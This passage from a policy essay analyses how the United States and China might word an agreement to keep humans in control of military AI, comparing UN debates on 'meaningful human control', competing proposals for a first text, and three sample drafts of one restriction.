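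The first accusation is also most likely to arise here. In the same interview Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the American lead in AI was the best defence against them.

In all three cases, a rival can see some of the effects but not the approval. A satellite photo of a destroyed building cannot show whether an officer spent 20 minutes, one minute, or no time on the decision. More exact wording would not reveal this unless it also required records.

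### "Meaningful human control" at the United Nations

Diplomats have argued about similar words for more than a decade. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase spread through the talks on autonomous weapons that began in Geneva the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

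The phrase "meaningful human control" was attractive partly because nobody wants to argue against it. Some delegations took it to require that a person approve each target. Others thought people could exercise control earlier, by testing a weapon well and limiting where and for how long it operates. The first reading would rule out the automatic guns on warships, while the second would allow them and perhaps many other weapons.

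The United States preferred its own wording to "meaningful human control". A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American delegates argued that control is not valuable in itself, because a guided missile that corrects its own course may hit the right target more often than one a person steers. "Appropriate" is at least as vague as "meaningful", but it lets the armed forces judge what is appropriate. Some supervised systems that automatically defend ships and bases are also exempt from the special review that the directive requires for other autonomous weapons.

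China has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but in wording that would forbid very little. In 2018 it backed a ban on using these weapons, but not on developing them. It then described them by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn to exceed human expectations. In a 2022 paper it distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have these features, from "acceptable" ones. A weapon with an off switch would not count as unacceptable under this definition, even if it chose every target itself.

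These positions suggest how the two governments would interpret the Shenzhen understanding. Both could approve of the officer with 600 targets, since an American official could say that the level of human involvement was appropriate and a Chinese official could say that a person was able to stop the system.

The Geneva talks work by consensus, so their wording reflects compromise. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, which keep humans responsible for decisions on using weapons but leave out the phrase "meaningful human control". A later draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term. The General Assembly endorsed further talks in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour but opposed a similar resolution in 2025. The negotiators were due to report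 to a review conference in November 2026, the same month as the Shenzhen meeting.

Still, the vague phrase was useful because it kept the subject on the agenda and made governments explain what they thought a human should do. Then, in 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed rules that would be easier to apply. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack. Delegations will find it harder to disagree about how long a drone searched for targets than about whether human control over it was meaningful.

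### What the talks should try to achieve

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. They argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Few people in this debate object to talking, but there is disagreement about whether there should be a first text and what it should contain.

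Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who write on technology policy, favour exchanges or parallel steps without negotiated limits. So does Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. This approach largely avoids the problem of wording. If each government, fearing biological weapons itself, tests whether its own models could help make them, the two don't have to agree on a definition of "dangerous". They can compare methods and adopt what is useful.

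Parallel steps have worked with nuclear weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service, much faster than negotiators could have agreed on a treaty. But there were no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything Gorbachev promised.

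This approach restrains a government only from what it already wants to avoid. If either government thinks a programme could decide the next war, it will not slow that programme just because the other might do the same. Exchanges can also help a rival, which can learn which abilities to train from a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid.

Paul Triolo, an analyst who advises companies on China's technology sector, favours red lines that both governments accept in advance over threats by one against the other. The Lima statement is the existing example. Such a limit works best where the forbidden act is rare and easy to name, and where neither side would gain much from it. Launching nuclear weapons without a human decision meets those conditions, unlike "major military action". Few acts may therefore qualify, but agreeing on even a few could be worthwhile because the two governments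 would learn how to put a shared fear into words, with less at stake than in a dispute over their most valuable systems.

Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, looks to constraints on development instead. The case for this is strong, because a promise about use leaves the capability in place, and a government that has built an autonomous weapon can quickly change its orders. A government that has removed the capability, or never built it, would take longer to reverse course and leave more evidence for outsiders to notice. But constraints on development demand the most from both sides. They require compute limits, which better algorithms soon weaken, and probably inspections of each other's data centres. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

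The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, wants the talks to have defined deliverables. This also requires precision, but about the work of the talks, which is much easier to achieve. The governments could promise to name the incident channel's staff by 1 March, test the line every month and exchange lists of reportable incidents by June. It would be clear whether each had done these things on time. Neither would have to reveal anything about its best models or settle what "human control" means, and if one missed a date, the other would have an early warning that the talks were not serious.

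The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes signing anything. One argument for this position is that a vague promise could make only the United States hold back, because journalists, courts and Congress can expose an American violation, while a Chinese one may stay secret. That would be a serious objection to a vague limit on training or chips. It is weaker against the Shenzhen understanding, because all three of Bessent's versions let both armed forces continue what they are doing.

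This is also the best reason for McGuire's approach. If a text requires neither side to give anything up, R Street has little reason to fear it, but it also does little good for the world. A first text can still be useful as a basis for later ones, but only if the governments intend to write them.

### One restriction in three wordings

The choice between breadth and precision is easier to judge with a single restriction in front of us. Here is a broad version, close to Bessent's account:

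> Neither side shall allow AI to carry out a major military action without human involvement.

An exact version might be:

> Neither side shall fire a missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres at a target on land unless a commissioned officer has approved that target within the previous 24 hours. Each side shall record every approval and keep the record for ten years.

A broad version with lists might be:

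> Neither party shall allow AI to begin a use of force that no human has decided on. This includes launching nuclear weapons, firing missiles with a range of more than 500 kilometres, and cyber operations that shut down a power grid, a hospital or a nuclear command network. It does not include defending a ship or base against missiles in flight, if an officer switched on the automatic mode within the previous 12 hours. The parties shall review the lists every six months. The lists stay in force until both parties agree to change them.

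| | Broad | Exact | Broad with lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sign | both governments, almost at once | governments willing to keep records that a rival may ask to see | both, after their armed forces have agreed to the lists |
| Officer with 600 targets | allowed | allowed, if the officer signs | allowed |
| Automatic defence of a ship | disputed | not covered | allowed for 12 hours |
| Cyber operation by AI agents | disputed | not covered | covered if it shuts down a listed target |
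| What a rival could check | almost nothing | the missile's flight, and the record if it sees one | the same, and the damage from a cyberattack |
| Likely quarrel | what "major" and "involved" mean | missiles with a range of 490 kilometres, and drones | whether a human "decided", and acts on neither list |

The broad version is the easiest to sign because it settles none of the difficult cases. The precise version settles the cases it covers but leaves out cyber operations, which the two governments already accuse each other of conducting. It also encourages companies to design products that fall just within the limits, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20 chips.

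Unlike the broad text, the version with lists allows the automatic guns without also allowing attack drones. In the cyber case, it would cover the power outage, but it is unclear whether it would cover the code hidden beforehand. The parties could add planting such code to the list, but both countries' spies would probably object. As in any treaty between two rivals, either country could veto the change.

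None of the three would stop the officer who approves a target every minute. The text would need another number to do that, such as a maximum of three approvals per officer per hour. Armed forces would resist such a limit, partly because a rival who knew how many officers approve targets could then calculate how many strikes those forces could carry out in a day.

The records in the exact version could have some value as evidence, because a government could enable its rival to detect an approval forged after a disputed strike. Each night, the government would run its log of approvals through a standard hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, and send the rival only the code. The rival could not work out the log from the code. If a dispute arose, the government could show the rival that night's log, and the rival would run it through the same function. A matching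 code would show that nobody had changed the log since that night, but not that the officer had thought about the target or even that a human had signed the approval.

There is a good case for starting with broad wording for these restrictions if the text includes a deadline for making it more specific. The governments could publish the general promise now and commit to exchanging lists within six months. Before signing, both delegations could sort the missile-defence, target-list and cyber cases, and some others, without seeing each other's answers. The cases they agreed on would give them the first entries for the lists, and they would learn where they disagreed before a strike or a blackout made each side suspect the other of lying.

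Broad wording is a worse choice if the parties set no date for defining it. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention left "law enforcement" undefined and took decades to vote on what it meant. The United States and China have even less reason to settle definitions quickly, because both are building military AI in the meantime.

The governments would also have to publish the same promise. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could issue a single sentence in English and Chinese.
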